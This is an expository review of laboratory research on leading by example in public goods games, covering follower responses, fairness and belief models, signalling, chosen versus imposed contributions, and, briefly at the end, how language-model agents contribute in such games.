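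Gürerk and colleagues separated some of these influences by also accounting for what the other followers gave in the previous round. They estimated that followers gave 0.44 more tokens for each extra token from the leader, and 0.37 more for each extra token in the other followers' previous average. With a response of 0.44 tokens to the leader, a leader who gives one more token loses 0.07 tokens in that round.

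A lasting change in the leader's behaviour could have a larger effect. If the leader gives one more token in every round, each follower gives 0.44 more at first, then slightly more in each later round as the other followers also increase their contributions. If both numbers are causal effects, each follower's increase approaches 0.44 / (1 − 0.37) = 0.70, very close to the pooled slope of 0.68. The pooled slope may therefore be about right for a leader who is consistently generous over many rounds, but too high for one generous act.

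Evidence from single-round games supports the same conclusion. Cartwright and Lovett found a slope of 0.63 among conditional cooperators at an MPCR of 0.4. If their other participants did not respond to the leader, the average slope across all participants would be about 0.4, which is below break-even. To measure the causal effect of the leader's contribution directly, an experimenter would have to set the amount instead of letting the leader choose it.

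### When a leader makes no difference

Eichenseer's dissertation lists 11 experiments that compared randomly chosen leaders with no leader. Contributions were significantly higher with a leader in six experiments, not significantly different in four, and significantly lower in one (Rivas and Sutter).

In Gächter and Renner's experiment, one of the four, the 12 groups with a leader gave an average of 9.6 tokens out of 20, and the 12 leaderless groups gave 10.2 (p = 0.603). The leaders clearly influenced their followers, who gave more when the leader gave more, even in the last round, when they had no strategic reason to. But followers gave about 1.6 tokens less than their leader, and the leaders reduced their own contributions over time.

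Contributions also depended heavily on how a group started. After the first round, followers' expectations about one another were shaped more by what the other followers had given before than by what the leader had just given. In the published version, *Leaders as role models and 'belief managers' in social dilemmas*, Gächter and Renner (2018) conclude that a leader can hardly correct a poor start. Even an influential leader may therefore not help the group, since one who begins with modest contributions can hold it at a level that it would have reached, or exceeded, without a leader.

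Gürerk and colleagues also found no benefit, as contributions averaged 9.8 tokens in groups with a leader and 11.3 in groups without (p = 0.564). The average was slightly lower with a leader in both experiments, but neither is strong evidence that leaders have no effect. The estimates are imprecise because contributions differ widely between groups and each experiment had 12 groups of each kind. The rough 95% interval for the effect runs from −21 to +15 points in the first experiment and from −29 to +14 in the second. Both intervals include the 11-point effect from the meta-analysis.

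### When a leader does harm

The clearest case of harm comes from India. Keuschnigg and Schikora (2014), in *The Dark Side of Leadership*, recruited 432 male Hindu and Muslim students in Mangalore for a single-round, four-player game with an MPCR of 0.5. Participants earned 300 rupees on average, at least two and a half times the local daily minimum wage. They picked typically Hindu or Muslim pseudonyms so that everyone could tell the religion of the other three players.

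Contributions averaged 58.9% of the endowment without a leader and 45.4% with one (p < 0.001). Almost all of the difference came from religiously mixed groups. These groups gave 60% without a leader, no less than groups of a single religion, but much less with one. Groups of a single religion gave about the same amount with or without a leader.

Leaders of mixed groups gave only 44% of their endowment, perhaps because they expected little from their followers. In groups of a single religion, followers added about 3 rupees for every 10 from the leader. In mixed groups they did not respond on average, although followers who shared the leader's religion still did. A leader breaks even in this game when followers add about 3.3 rupees for every 10 from the leader, so a generous leader would fall slightly short in a single-religion group and, on average, gain nothing from followers' responses in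 a mixed one. Consistent with this, leaders of single-religion groups who gave at least half of their endowment increased their money by 49%, compared with 59% for players in leaderless groups.

In mixed groups without a leader, 45% of participants gave exactly half. Keuschnigg and Schikora suggest that people who are unsure about one another choose an obvious number, and that half is no longer the obvious choice when a leader gives little. Followers in mixed groups gave less after a low contribution from the leader, but they did not give more after a high one.

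A bad example also lowered contributions in a German experiment on groups with changing membership. In *Leadership in a Public Goods Experiment with Permanent and Temporary Members* (Angelova, Güth and Kocher, 2019), two members of each group of four stayed for all ten rounds, while the other two moved to a new group after every round. Either the permanent pair or the temporary pair contributed first, or everyone contributed at once. The average contribution was 11.5 tokens out of 20 when nobody led, 10.2 when the permanent members led and 7.5 when the temporary members led. Only the average under temporary leaders differed significantly from the average without leaders.

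Temporary leaders started with low contributions. Permanent members followed them closely, contributing 0.80 tokens more for each extra token in the leaders' average. The next temporary leaders responded to the permanent members' reduced contributions by giving less themselves. Contributions fell even though the 0.80 slope was higher than in the meta-analysis, because members who closely match a leader who gives little also give little.

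These two experiments don't meet the conditions of the main meta-analysis, one because it had a single round and the other because its groups changed and had two leaders at a time. The pooled estimate of 11 points comes from stable groups with one leader and, in most cases, no obvious social divisions, so it might not apply to other groups.

### Leaders who can reward or punish

Leaders outside the laboratory can usually do more than set an example. Eichenseer finds that leadership is generally more effective when leaders can reward or punish. In Güth and colleagues' experiment, for instance, groups contributed considerably more when the leader could also exclude a member.

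The rewards and punishments themselves could cause this, regardless of who controls them. Gürerk and colleagues tested this with 72 groups. In some groups only the leader could raise or lower others' earnings, and in some leaderless groups every member could. Each point a player spent raised or lowered the recipient's earnings by three points. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

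| | No rewards or punishments | Rewards | Punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a leader | 9.8 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| Without a leader | 11.3 | 15.9 | 16.9 |

Both tools raised contributions, but having a leader did not increase their effect. Leaderless groups contributed more on average than groups with a leader in all three columns, but none of these differences was significant.

Followers also paid less attention to the leader's example when the leader had other means of influence. The average correlation between leaders' and followers' contributions was 0.75 with the example alone, 0.50 when the leader could punish and 0.21 when the leader could reward. But leaders used punishment more effectively than equals did. Followers raised their next contribution by 1.2 tokens for each punishment point from a leader and by 0.35 for each point from an equal. Leaders were also less likely than equals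 to punish people who had contributed more than the punisher.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar increase, from 7.6 tokens with the example alone to 12.8 when leaders could reward and 14.4 when they could punish. They had no groups in which ordinary members held these powers, so they could not test whether a leader was necessary. Leaders who could reward paid for the rewards out of their own earnings and ended with 21.0 tokens a round, while their followers ended with 32.9. Leaders who could punish earned 25.5, almost as much as their followers' 27.2.

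## Why followers follow: fairness, beliefs and information

In most leader experiments, followers can keep all their money without penalty, yet many give more when the leader gives more. Researchers have three main explanations. Followers may think it unfair to end up richer than someone who gave. They may take a generous gift as a sign that the other followers will give too. Or, if the leader knows more than they do about the public good's value, they may conclude from the gift that it is worth paying for.

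### A dislike of unequal earnings

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike earning less than others, and that some also dislike earning more. Eisenkopf and Kölpin built this idea into a simplified leader game. It lasts one round, and each player has an endowment of 1 and either gives all of it or keeps it. They write q for the MPCR. A player's satisfaction is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − α × (average amount others are ahead) − βᵢ × (average amount others are behind)

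Both averages cover all N − 1 other players, counting gaps in the opposite direction as zero. Everyone has the same α, the dislike of being behind. Free riders have a β of 0, so they don't mind being ahead. Conditional cooperators have a β above 1 − q but no larger than α. All players know the expected share of free riders, x, but not who the free riders are.

The pot pays everyone the same amount, so a player who keeps the endowment earns exactly 1 more than a player who gives it. Consider a conditional cooperator in a leaderless group who expects the other conditional cooperators to give. Giving lowers this player's own earnings by 1 − q. It also puts the player behind the free riders, at a cost of αx, but it avoids being ahead of the contributors, which would cost β(1 − x). The player therefore gives if

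β(1 − x) − αx > 1 − q

Solving for x gives the largest share of free riders at which conditional cooperators still contribute, shown in the first row of the table.

| Who is deciding | Gives if x is below | With N = 4, q = 0.4, α = 1, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, no leader | (q + β − 1) / (α + β) | 11.1% |
| Conditional cooperator, leader gave | (q + β − 1) / (α + β) × (N − 1) / (N − 2) | 16.7% |
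| Conditional cooperator, leader gave nothing | [q − 1 − α / (N − 1) + β(N − 2) / (N − 1)] / (α + β) × (N − 1) / (N − 2) | −33.3% |
| Leader whom conditional cooperators would copy | (qN − 1) / (α + q(N − 1)) | 27.3% |

After the leader gives, a follower in a group of four knows that one of the three other players has contributed. Only the other two might be free riders, so the follower can tolerate a higher share of free riders in the population. If the leader gives nothing, at least a third of the other players are not contributing, which is three times the 11.1% that a conditional cooperator would accept. The limit on the share of free riders in the population is then negative, so no follower contributes even if all followers are conditional cooperators.

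If the leader keeps the endowment, everyone else does too, and the leader's satisfaction is 1. If the leader gives, the leader's satisfaction is q + q(N − 1)(1 − x) − αx, where x is the share of followers who free ride, because the conditional cooperators also give and the free riders earn more than the leader. Giving is better for the leader as long as x is below 27.3%.

In this model, having a leader raises the maximum share of free riders at which cooperation is possible from 11.1% to 16.7%. If 14% of the population are free riders, for example, nobody gives without a leader, but when there is one, the leader gives and the conditional cooperators follow. At 20%, a leader would still be willing to give if the conditional cooperators followed, but they would not, so the leader keeps the money. A leader may also help below 11.1%, because a leaderless group can settle into an outcome where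 nobody gives and nobody wants to be the only giver.

The leader's limit does not depend on β, so even a free rider should give when leading. This would explain why leaders put up with earning less than their followers, since they still earn more by giving than by keeping. But in Cartwright and Lovett's experiment, free riders gave little on average as leaders, even when a generous example would have earned them more. Many real free riders therefore don't seem to reason this way.

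The model also predicts that group size has opposite effects on leaders and followers. With six players and the same values of q, α and β, the leader's limit rises to 46.7%, but the limit for followers after a gift falls to 13.9% because one leader's decision is weaker evidence about a larger group. The prediction fits the meta-analysis, in which leaders gave more and followers responded less in larger groups, although the evidence for that pattern is thin.

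The thresholds are too low to be realistic forecasts. Fischbacher and his co-authors classified 30% of students in one experiment and 23% in another as free riders. With four players and an MPCR of 0.4, the leaderless limit is at most 20% for any α and β the model allows, so the model predicts that nobody in those experiments would contribute. Yet contributions in the second experiment started at around 8 tokens out of 20. Real players can give part of their endowment, and they may underestimate how many free riders there are. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of a leader's effect than to its size.

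A more serious problem is that conditional cooperators should be much more common when the MPCR is high, because they then need less dislike of being ahead (β). They need a β above 0.8 when the MPCR is 0.2, but only above 0.2 when it is 0.8. In Cartwright and Lovett's leader games, however, they were only slightly more common at an MPCR of 0.8 than at 0.2. A dislike of unequal earnings probably explains some of why followers match their leader, but hardly all of it.

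### What followers expect of one another

The fairness model assumes that everyone knows the share of free riders. Strangers in a real group don't know this share, and Eisenkopf and Kölpin point out that followers may use the leader's decision to update their guess. Gächter and Renner measured such guesses directly.

The 96 students played ten rounds in 24 fixed groups, half of which had a leader. After seeing the leader's contribution, each follower estimated how much the two other followers would give on average. Leaders estimated the average of their three followers, and players in leaderless groups estimated the average of the other three members. An estimate within half a token of the truth earned 20 money units. A less accurate one earned 10 units divided by the size of the error.

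In the first round, leaders gave between 5 and 20 tokens. The more they gave, the more their followers expected from one another, and followers gave close to what they expected. From the second round on, followers could also go by what had happened before. Gächter and Renner estimated that

expected gift of other followers = 0.373 × leader's gift now + 0.519 × other followers' last average gift + 0.087 × own last expectation

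In groups without a leader, the weights were 0.629 on what the others had just given and 0.329 on the player's own last expectation.

Players with the same expectation gave nearly the same amount whether or not they had a leader. For each extra token they expected from others, they gave 0.92 more tokens in groups with a leader and 0.89 more in groups without. The leader therefore seems to change what followers expect rather than how they respond to it. In the published version of the study, Gächter and Renner call leaders "belief managers".

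One more token from the leader seems to raise each follower's gift by about 0.34 tokens in the same round through expectations (0.373 × 0.92). Gürerk and colleagues estimated a total same-round response of 0.44 in a game with the same payoffs. If the two experiments are comparable, expectations could account for about three quarters of that response.

That share may be too high. Gächter and Renner's estimate of how expectations affect gifts does not separately account for the leader's gift, so it may include some direct copying of the leader. The experiment also measured expectations but did not vary them. Someone who already plans to give 8 tokens may assume that others will do the same, so the plan would cause the expectation. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to change followers' expectations while keeping the leader's gift the same.

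Expectations also help explain why groups that start with low contributions tend to stay low. A group's average contribution in the first round closely predicted its average over the other nine, though less closely in groups with a leader. Each extra token in the first-round average went with 0.98 more tokens per round afterwards in groups without a leader and 0.91 more in groups with one.

Gächter and Renner's estimates are a little more encouraging than their conclusion that a leader can hardly correct a poor start. The calculation below uses the estimated weights above and the estimated link between expectations and gifts. It assumes that a leader gives 5 tokens until followers' behavior stabilizes, then gives 15 in every later round.

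| | Before the change | 1st round after | 2nd round | 3rd round | 5th round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gives | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Each follower expects from the others | 4.4 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Each follower gives | 4.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Leader earns | 21.9 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 23.6 | 24.7 |

The leader loses about 2 tokens in the first round after the change and is better off from the second round on. Followers might not respond to a sudden jump as these average weights imply, but most leaders in the experiment did not try anything like it. They gave roughly what they expected their followers to give, or slightly more, and cut their gifts as the followers cut theirs. Some of the persistence may therefore come from leaders giving up too early.

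### What the leader knows about the return

Outside the laboratory, a leader often knows more than the followers about whether a project is worthwhile. Followers can't just take the leader's word, because the leader gains from their contributions whether or not the project is any good. A leader who contributes money or effort is more convincing, because the leader gives something up. The economist Benjamin Hermalin developed this idea in 1998 as a theory of leadership by example. Economists call it signalling, because the contribution reveals what the leader knows about the project.

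Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested the idea with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 18 rounds, they randomly paired leaders with followers. Each player could keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution paid 0, 30 or 60 pence to each player, with equal probability. At 60 pence, contributing is the best choice even for a selfish player. At 30 pence, the pair faces a dilemma, because a contribution costs the contributor a net 10 pence but earns the other player 30.

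Potters and colleagues ran an experiment in which the leader always knew the return. They varied whether the follower also knew it, and whether the follower saw the leader's choice before deciding.

A selfish follower who knows nothing about the return expects 30 pence from contributing, so keeping the 40 pence is better. If the leader contributes, however, the return is probably 30 or 60, an average of 45, so contributing is better. A selfish leader can predict this. When the return is 30 pence, a leader who contributes earns 60, half of it from the follower's contribution, compared with 40 for keeping the money. The leader therefore contributes when the return is 30 or 60, and the follower copies. The pair does better than if both knew the return, because a selfish follower who knew it was 30 would keep the money.

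The first two rows of results below are for rounds with a return of 30 pence, and the last covers all rounds.

| | Follower knows the return, no example | Follower knows the return, leader's example | Follower doesn't know, no example | Follower doesn't know, leader's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who contributed | 16% | 27% | 15% | 75% |
| Followers who contributed | 27% | 9% | 29% | 64% |
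| Contributions per session, out of 216 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 117.3 |

When only the leader knew the return, showing the leader's choice to the follower raised total contributions by about half, and both players earned more. Followers copied 81% of contributions and 92% of refusals. Participants needed little practice. In the first round, 75% of leaders facing a return of 30 pence already contributed.

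When both players knew the return, the leader's example made no significant difference to total contributions. Followers still responded to the leader. At 30 pence, a third of them contributed when the leader had, and none did when the leader had not. But a leader only breaks even at that rate, so leaders had no financial reason to contribute, and most didn't. Potters and colleagues conclude that signalling rather than reciprocity made the example effective.

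### Why leading can work without private information

This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which leaders had no private information and still raised contributions by about 11 percentage points of the endowment. But Eisenkopf and Kölpin list five works that found a benefit from leading and four that could not confirm one, so the Nottingham result is not unusual. It may also have been close. At a return of 30 pence, 16% of leaders and 27% of followers contributed when they could not see each other's choices, or 43 contributions per 100 pairs. When followers saw the leader's choice first, each leader who contributed brought in another third of a contribution on average. The total would have passed 43 if more than about 32% of leaders had contributed, but only 27% did.

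The two kinds of experiment also differ in ways that may affect the result. Potters and colleagues changed the pairs after every round, whereas the groups in the meta-analysis stayed together, which gave followers a reason to keep the leader giving. Each pair also had only one follower, so the leader couldn't change what followers expected of one another. If beliefs matter as much as Gächter and Renner's estimates suggest, this removes much of the leader's influence. But stable groups with several followers don't always benefit from a leader. Gächter and Renner's groups stayed together and had three followers each, and they gave no more with a leader than without.

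Private information is therefore enough to make a leader's example effective, at least in a simple game, but it isn't necessary. Uncertainty about other things, such as players' endowments, may even weaken the effect. *Simultaneous and Sequential Provision under Endowment Heterogeneity* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Levati and co-authors with two richer and two poorer players in each group. Having a leader significantly raised contributions when everyone knew how the endowments were distributed, but not when they didn't. One possible reason is that followers who don't know a leader's endowment can't tell whether a small contribution is all the leader can afford.

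### Why moving in sequence might lower contributions

In 1994 the economist Hal Varian published a model with the opposite prediction, that a group should never provide more of a public good when one person gives first than when everyone gives at the same time. The model has two selfish players who know each other's preferences. Unlike in the standard game, each additional unit of the public good is worth less to them than the last. Each player would buy some amount if nobody else contributed, and the follower adds only enough to bring the leader's gift up to the follower's own amount.

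Suppose that G units of the good are worth 10 × ln G to Ann and 8 × ln G to Ben, and that a unit costs 1. Alone, Ann would buy 10 units and Ben would buy 8. If they choose at the same time, Ann buys 10 and Ben buys none. If Ann goes first, she buys none, because she knows that Ben will then buy 8. Those 8 units are worth 10 × ln 8 = 20.8 to her, compared with 10 × ln 10 − 10 = 13.0 if she buys 10 herself. The total therefore falls from 10 to 8. If Ben goes first, he buys none, Ann buys 10 and the total stays at 10.

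In this example, each unit the leader buys reduces the follower's purchase by one, a matching slope of −1. If people also want more of the public good as they get richer, the slope lies between −1 and 0, because the leader's gift in effect makes the follower richer. In the standard linear game, a selfish follower's slope is 0, so a sense of fairness or more optimistic expectations can easily produce a positive slope. In Varian's setting, fairness or optimism would first have to outweigh the follower's selfish reason to give less.

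*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested the model in the laboratory. Total contributions were lower when one player went first, as Varian predicted for selfish players. But followers seem to have cared about fairness here too, because some punished a leader's low contribution by giving less than would have been best for themselves. This led leaders to give more than they otherwise would have, and they did not gain the predicted advantage from going first.

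The harmful order may also be uncommon when people can choose when to give. *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010) reports that participants avoided the situation in which the person who places a higher value on the good commits to a low gift.

In a study published in October 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested Varian's hypothesis that moving in sequence should not raise total contributions. They used groups of three with unequal endowments and varied how a fixed total endowment was divided. In one version all three players choose at once, and in the other the richest chooses first and the other two then choose at the same time. Each comparison keeps the endowments the same, so a difference between the versions reflects the order of moves. Because the richest player always leads, the design can't show what would happen with a poorer leader.

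The players have Cobb–Douglas preferences, meaning that they want to spend a fixed share of their resources on each good. The effect of contributing in sequence then depends on how unequal the endowments are. The table shows the predicted total for three selfish players who each value private and public spending equally. The endowments are invented, not taken from the Kobe experiment.

| Endowments | Everyone chooses at once | Richest (or one of the equals) goes first |
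|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| 30, 15, 15 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 40, 10, 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

In the first two rows, the leader gives nothing and the followers pay. In the last, the followers are too poor to provide as much as the leader wants, so the leader pays for everything in both versions. *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2018) reports the related theoretical result that two donors with extremely unequal incomes do not mind whether they give together or in sequence. Very unequal groups are therefore useful for detecting other motives, because selfish players would give the same amounts in both versions. If poorer followers gave more after seeing a rich leader give, fairness or a change in expectations could explain it, but Varian's model could not.

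## Chosen and imposed contributions: whether the leader's intention matters

When a leader contributes 8 tokens, followers may respond to the amount or to the leader's willingness to give it. The usual leader game can't separate these explanations because the leader always chooses the amount. Experimenters can separate them by letting some leaders choose and setting the amount for others, for instance by rolling dice. If only the amount matters, followers should respond in the same way to chosen and imposed contributions.

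### Three meanings of voluntary leadership

Economists mostly use "voluntary leadership" for people who volunteer to go first. A group can also elect its leader, and a leader assigned the role may still choose how much to give.

Most experiments with "imposed" leaders impose only the role. Gächter and Renner's randomly picked leaders, for example, could give any amount. Comparing these leaders with volunteers can show whether it matters how people get the role, but not whether followers would respond differently to a contribution the leader did not choose.

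Elections add another influence, because followers help pick their leader. Arbak and Villeval (2013), in *Voluntary leadership*, describe an experiment by Levy and co-authors in which participants elected a leader based on the strategies candidates proposed. Participants followed a suggestion more readily when it came from a human leader than when a computer generated it. But voters presumably backed proposals they already liked, so their support does not show how they would have treated a leader who volunteered, or one picked at random who gave generously.

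### Outcomes and intentions

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, propose that people judge an act by both its result and the intention behind it:

kindness = intention factor × outcome term

The outcome term is how much more the receiver earns than the other person, and it is negative if the receiver earns less. The intention factor is 1 if the other person had a real alternative, meaning that they could have given less if they were generous or more if they were stingy. Otherwise it is ε, a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. Someone with an ε of 0 cares only about intended kindness, and someone with an ε of 1 only about results. In the model, people get satisfaction from raising the earnings of those who were kind to them and lowering the earnings of those who were unkind.

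Falk and Fischbacher based the model partly on a questionnaire. They asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that another person was dividing 10 Swiss francs between the two of them. The students rated each division from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind).

| The other person gives you | Free to choose any division | No alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 francs of 10 | +62.0 | +41.1 | +20.9 |
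| 2 francs of 10 | −71.9 | −31.5 | −40.4 |

Students rated a generous division as kinder, and a stingy one as less kind, when the other person had chosen it freely. They still gave clearly positive or negative ratings when the other person had no alternative, so the outcome also mattered. When the other person could have given less than 2 francs but not more, the rating for 2 francs was only −9.1. The divisions were hypothetical, however, and people may not be willing to pay to act on such ratings.

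### The predicted change of sign

A simplified version of this idea gives a prediction for the leader game. Suppose that a follower compares the leader's gift, g, with an amount that seems fair, r, and gives a tokens when the two are equal. If b is the matching slope for chosen gifts, then

follower's gift = a + b × (g − r) if the leader chose the amount

follower's gift = a + ε × b × (g − r) if someone else set it

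Followers' predicted contribution after a chosen gift, minus their predicted contribution after an imposed gift of the same size, is (1 − ε) × b × (g − r). A chosen gift should therefore draw less from followers than an equal imposed gift when the leader gives less than r, and more when the leader gives more than r. The invented numbers below use a = 4, b = 0.6, r = 5 and ε = 0.5.

| Leader gives | Follower gives, amount chosen | Follower gives, amount imposed | Difference |
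|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 4.9 | +0.9 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |

Followers give 4.0 tokens on average in both columns, but the slope is 0.6 for chosen gifts and 0.3 for imposed ones. An experimenter who compared only the overall averages would miss this effect of intention. In a four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, the break-even slope is 0.5, so a leader gains by giving more if followers respond as they do to chosen gifts, and loses if they respond as they do to imposed ones.

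A theory based on outcomes alone, such as Fehr and Schmidt's model of unequal earnings, has an ε of 1, so it predicts no difference between chosen and imposed contributions of any given amount. If the leader gives 8 tokens, each player's earnings are the same whether the leader or a die picked the number.

The prediction for low gifts depends on what followers think is fair. Falk and Fischbacher use equal earnings as the standard, by which a leader who gives nothing is not unkind to a follower who also gives nothing, since both earn the same amount. For a low gift to seem unkind, followers would have to believe that the leader owed the group something, such as half of the endowment. If they thought any gift was generous, r would be 0, and they would give more after a chosen gift than after an imposed gift of the same size, at every amount above zero.

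A change of sign also wouldn't prove that followers reward good intentions. A high gift that the leader chose freely may raise what followers expect of one another, while a gift set by dice gives them no reason to expect more. These expectations could produce the same pattern even if followers don't care what the leader intended. An experimenter could rule this out by using a single follower, or by measuring the expectations, as Gächter and Renner did.

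Followers may also doubt a generous leader's motives, because a large gift may look more like an investment than a kindness.

### Volunteers and appointed leaders

*The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008), the working paper behind their 2011 article, reports the largest advantage for volunteers. Students in Jena played in fixed groups of four, with 25 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.4. In 17 groups, anyone could become the leader by giving first within 60 seconds. Another 14 groups had imposed leaders, in an order copied from the volunteer groups. For example, if member 3 of a volunteer group led in the fifth round, member 3 of the matched group had to lead in that round.

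Over the first 16 rounds, members gave an average of 15.7 tokens in groups with volunteer leaders, 8.7 in groups with imposed leaders, and 10.0 in groups that always played without a leader. Eichenseer counts the drop from 10.0 to 8.7 as significant, but Rivas and Sutter found no significant difference between imposed leaders and no leader in their own regression. The gap between leaders' and followers' contributions was about the same whether or not the leader had volunteered, so both gave more in the volunteer groups.

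Haigner and Wakolbinger (2010), in *To lead or not to lead*, also found that groups with voluntary leaders did better than groups with involuntary ones. They offered the role to one randomly selected member of each group, but only 5 of the 18 accepted, so the result is based on very few volunteers.

Arbak and Villeval found a much smaller advantage. Their 141 participants in Lyon played in groups of three that changed every round, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. Anyone who wanted to lead named an amount, and if several people did, the computer picked one at random. In some sessions, the computer instead chose the leader from the whole group during rounds 11 to 20. The table compares these rounds with the same rounds in sessions with volunteers. For volunteers, the leaders' average includes the amounts named by candidates the computer did not pick.

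| Rounds 11 to 20 | Volunteer leaders | Imposed leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gift | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Each follower's gift | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Followers' combined gifts, relative to the leader's | 0.78 | 1.04 |

In Arbak and Villeval's experiment, leaders who volunteered contributed more than imposed leaders, but their followers contributed no more than the followers of imposed leaders. After accounting for the size of the leader's contribution, Arbak and Villeval found weak evidence that followers gave slightly more under imposed leaders across the whole experiment.

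Arbak and Villeval's results may differ from Rivas and Sutter's because the groups in Jena stayed together, so a generous volunteer could raise what the same followers gave in later rounds. In Lyon, the followers moved to new groups. Arbak and Villeval suggest instead that the results differ because they allowed only one leader per group. That seems less likely, since Rivas and Sutter's working paper also describes one leader at a time, with the others giving simultaneously once someone had gone first.

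### Why self-selection makes these results hard to interpret

People who volunteer to lead may differ from those who don't. Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger (2012), in *Who are the voluntary leaders?*, tested this with 40 participants in Montpellier. They classified each person using Fischbacher and colleagues' table of conditional contributions. The participants then played 20 rounds in fixed groups, where anyone could lead by giving first. Conditional cooperators led in 32% of rounds and free riders in 16%, and no free rider led in the first round.

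Volunteer leaders gave 12.8 tokens out of 20 on average, compared with 7.2 for followers. But conditional cooperators didn't give significantly more than free riders when they led. Some free riders may have volunteered because they expected others to match them.

Préget and colleagues give two possible explanations for why groups with volunteer leaders did better in earlier experiments. Generous people may be more likely to volunteer, or followers may respond more favorably to someone who chose to lead. Rivas and Sutter's copied order can't distinguish between these explanations because it matches when the member in each position leads, but not what kind of person that member is.

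Self-selection also changes who follows. In Lyon, volunteers whom the computer did not choose as leaders became followers and could change their contributions. They gave 10.2 tokens on average, compared with 2.9 for people who had not volunteered, although the second figure includes rounds without a leader. When the computer picks leaders from the whole group, more of these generous people become followers. This may be why imposed leaders in Lyon seemed to have as much influence as volunteers.

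Among rejected candidates, men cut their gifts by 27% on average, while women raised theirs by 15%. Arbak and Villeval think some of the men wanted the status of leading, whereas the women's behavior fits altruism or conditional cooperation better. Money probably didn't motivate most volunteers, since leaders earned about 19.5 tokens a round and would have had 20 if nobody in their group had given anything.

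Comparing rounds with and without a volunteer is an even less reliable way to measure a leader's effect. In Montpellier, members gave only 1.4 tokens on average when nobody volunteered, but most of these rounds were near the end, when cooperation was already declining. The lack of a volunteer was also a sign that nobody wanted to give.

Similarly, groups that vote to have a leader may do well because they were already cooperative. Rivas and Sutter let groups vote before rounds 17 and 21, and a group could have a leader only if all four members agreed. People whose groupmates had given more in the first 16 rounds were more likely to vote in favor.

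### When chance makes the first move

These problems disappear if the experimenter assigns the roles and also varies whether the first mover controls the amount. *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) did this in a two-player game. Both players started with 12 points. The first mover could take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, which the experimenter tripled. The second mover could then transfer up to 18 points to reward the first mover or spend up to 6 to punish them, and each point spent on punishment reduced the first mover's total by 3. Second movers answered by the strategy method.

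In one version, the first mover chose how much to give or take. In the other, the experimenter set the amount by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of the second mover. People might resent dice that are likely to produce a bad result, so Falk and colleagues matched the odds to the choices people had made in an earlier experiment. There was a 24% chance of the largest gift and a 7% chance that the maximum would be taken. Second movers also saw these percentages when the first mover chose, so that expectations would be similar in both versions.

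Second movers rewarded gifts and punished takings substantially less when dice set the first mover's move than when the first mover chose it. As predicted, choice therefore improved the response to gifts and worsened the response to takings. About 30% of second movers neither rewarded nor punished when dice set the move, but none behaved this way when a person chose it. On average, second movers still responded weakly to moves set by dice, so neither outcomes nor intentions alone can explain the results.

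The effect could well be smaller in a public goods game. Falk and colleagues cite four earlier experiments that found little or no sign that people reward kind intentions, and they suggest several reasons. In some of these experiments, first movers could be more or less kind but could not hurt anyone. In some, returning a kindness also raised the players' total earnings, so people might have done it whatever the first mover intended. The leader game has both features, since a leader can't take tokens from followers and every token a follower contributes raises the group's total earnings.

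The evidence that intentions matter is more consistent when someone is treated badly. In a 1995 experiment by Blount, people accepted low offers much more often when the offers were random than when another person had made them. Falk and colleagues had some doubts about the design, partly because participants in only one version had to decide in both roles. Still, Blount's result and the larger gap for stingy divisions in the questionnaire suggest that whether a leader chose the gift may matter more when the gift is low than when it is high. But a leader who gives little takes nothing from anyone, so followers may not see a low gift as harm.

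Eisenkopf and Kölpin wrote in 2023 that they knew of no leader experiment that had separated outcomes from intentions in sufficient detail. They proposed changing the leader's options so that the same gift looks kind in one version and unkind in another. For example, 5 tokens could be the most one leader can give and the least another can give. Falk and co-authors had earlier used this method in an experiment with offers to divide 10 units of money. Responders rejected an offer of 2 in 44% of cases when the proposer could have offered 5, but in 27% when the only alternative was 8. In a 2026 experiment with language-model agents and people, Wang, Li and colleagues instead varied whether the leader's gift was chosen or imposed.

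## How language-model agents play public goods games

An agent's response to a leader depends partly on how it plays without one, and language models vary widely in how they do. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. A result for one company's model is therefore weak evidence about how another company's model will play.

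### How much agents give

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had a group of five copies of the same model play for 20 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and the MPCR was 0.32. The table shows the results when the agents could not communicate.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to give anything at all |
|---|---|---|
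| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.4 | 64% |
| Grok 3 | 1.5 | 16% |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 0% |

Four of the models contributed an average of close to half of their endowment over all 20 rounds, which is about what people contribute at the start of a game. Grok 3 and Qwen Plus came close to free riding.

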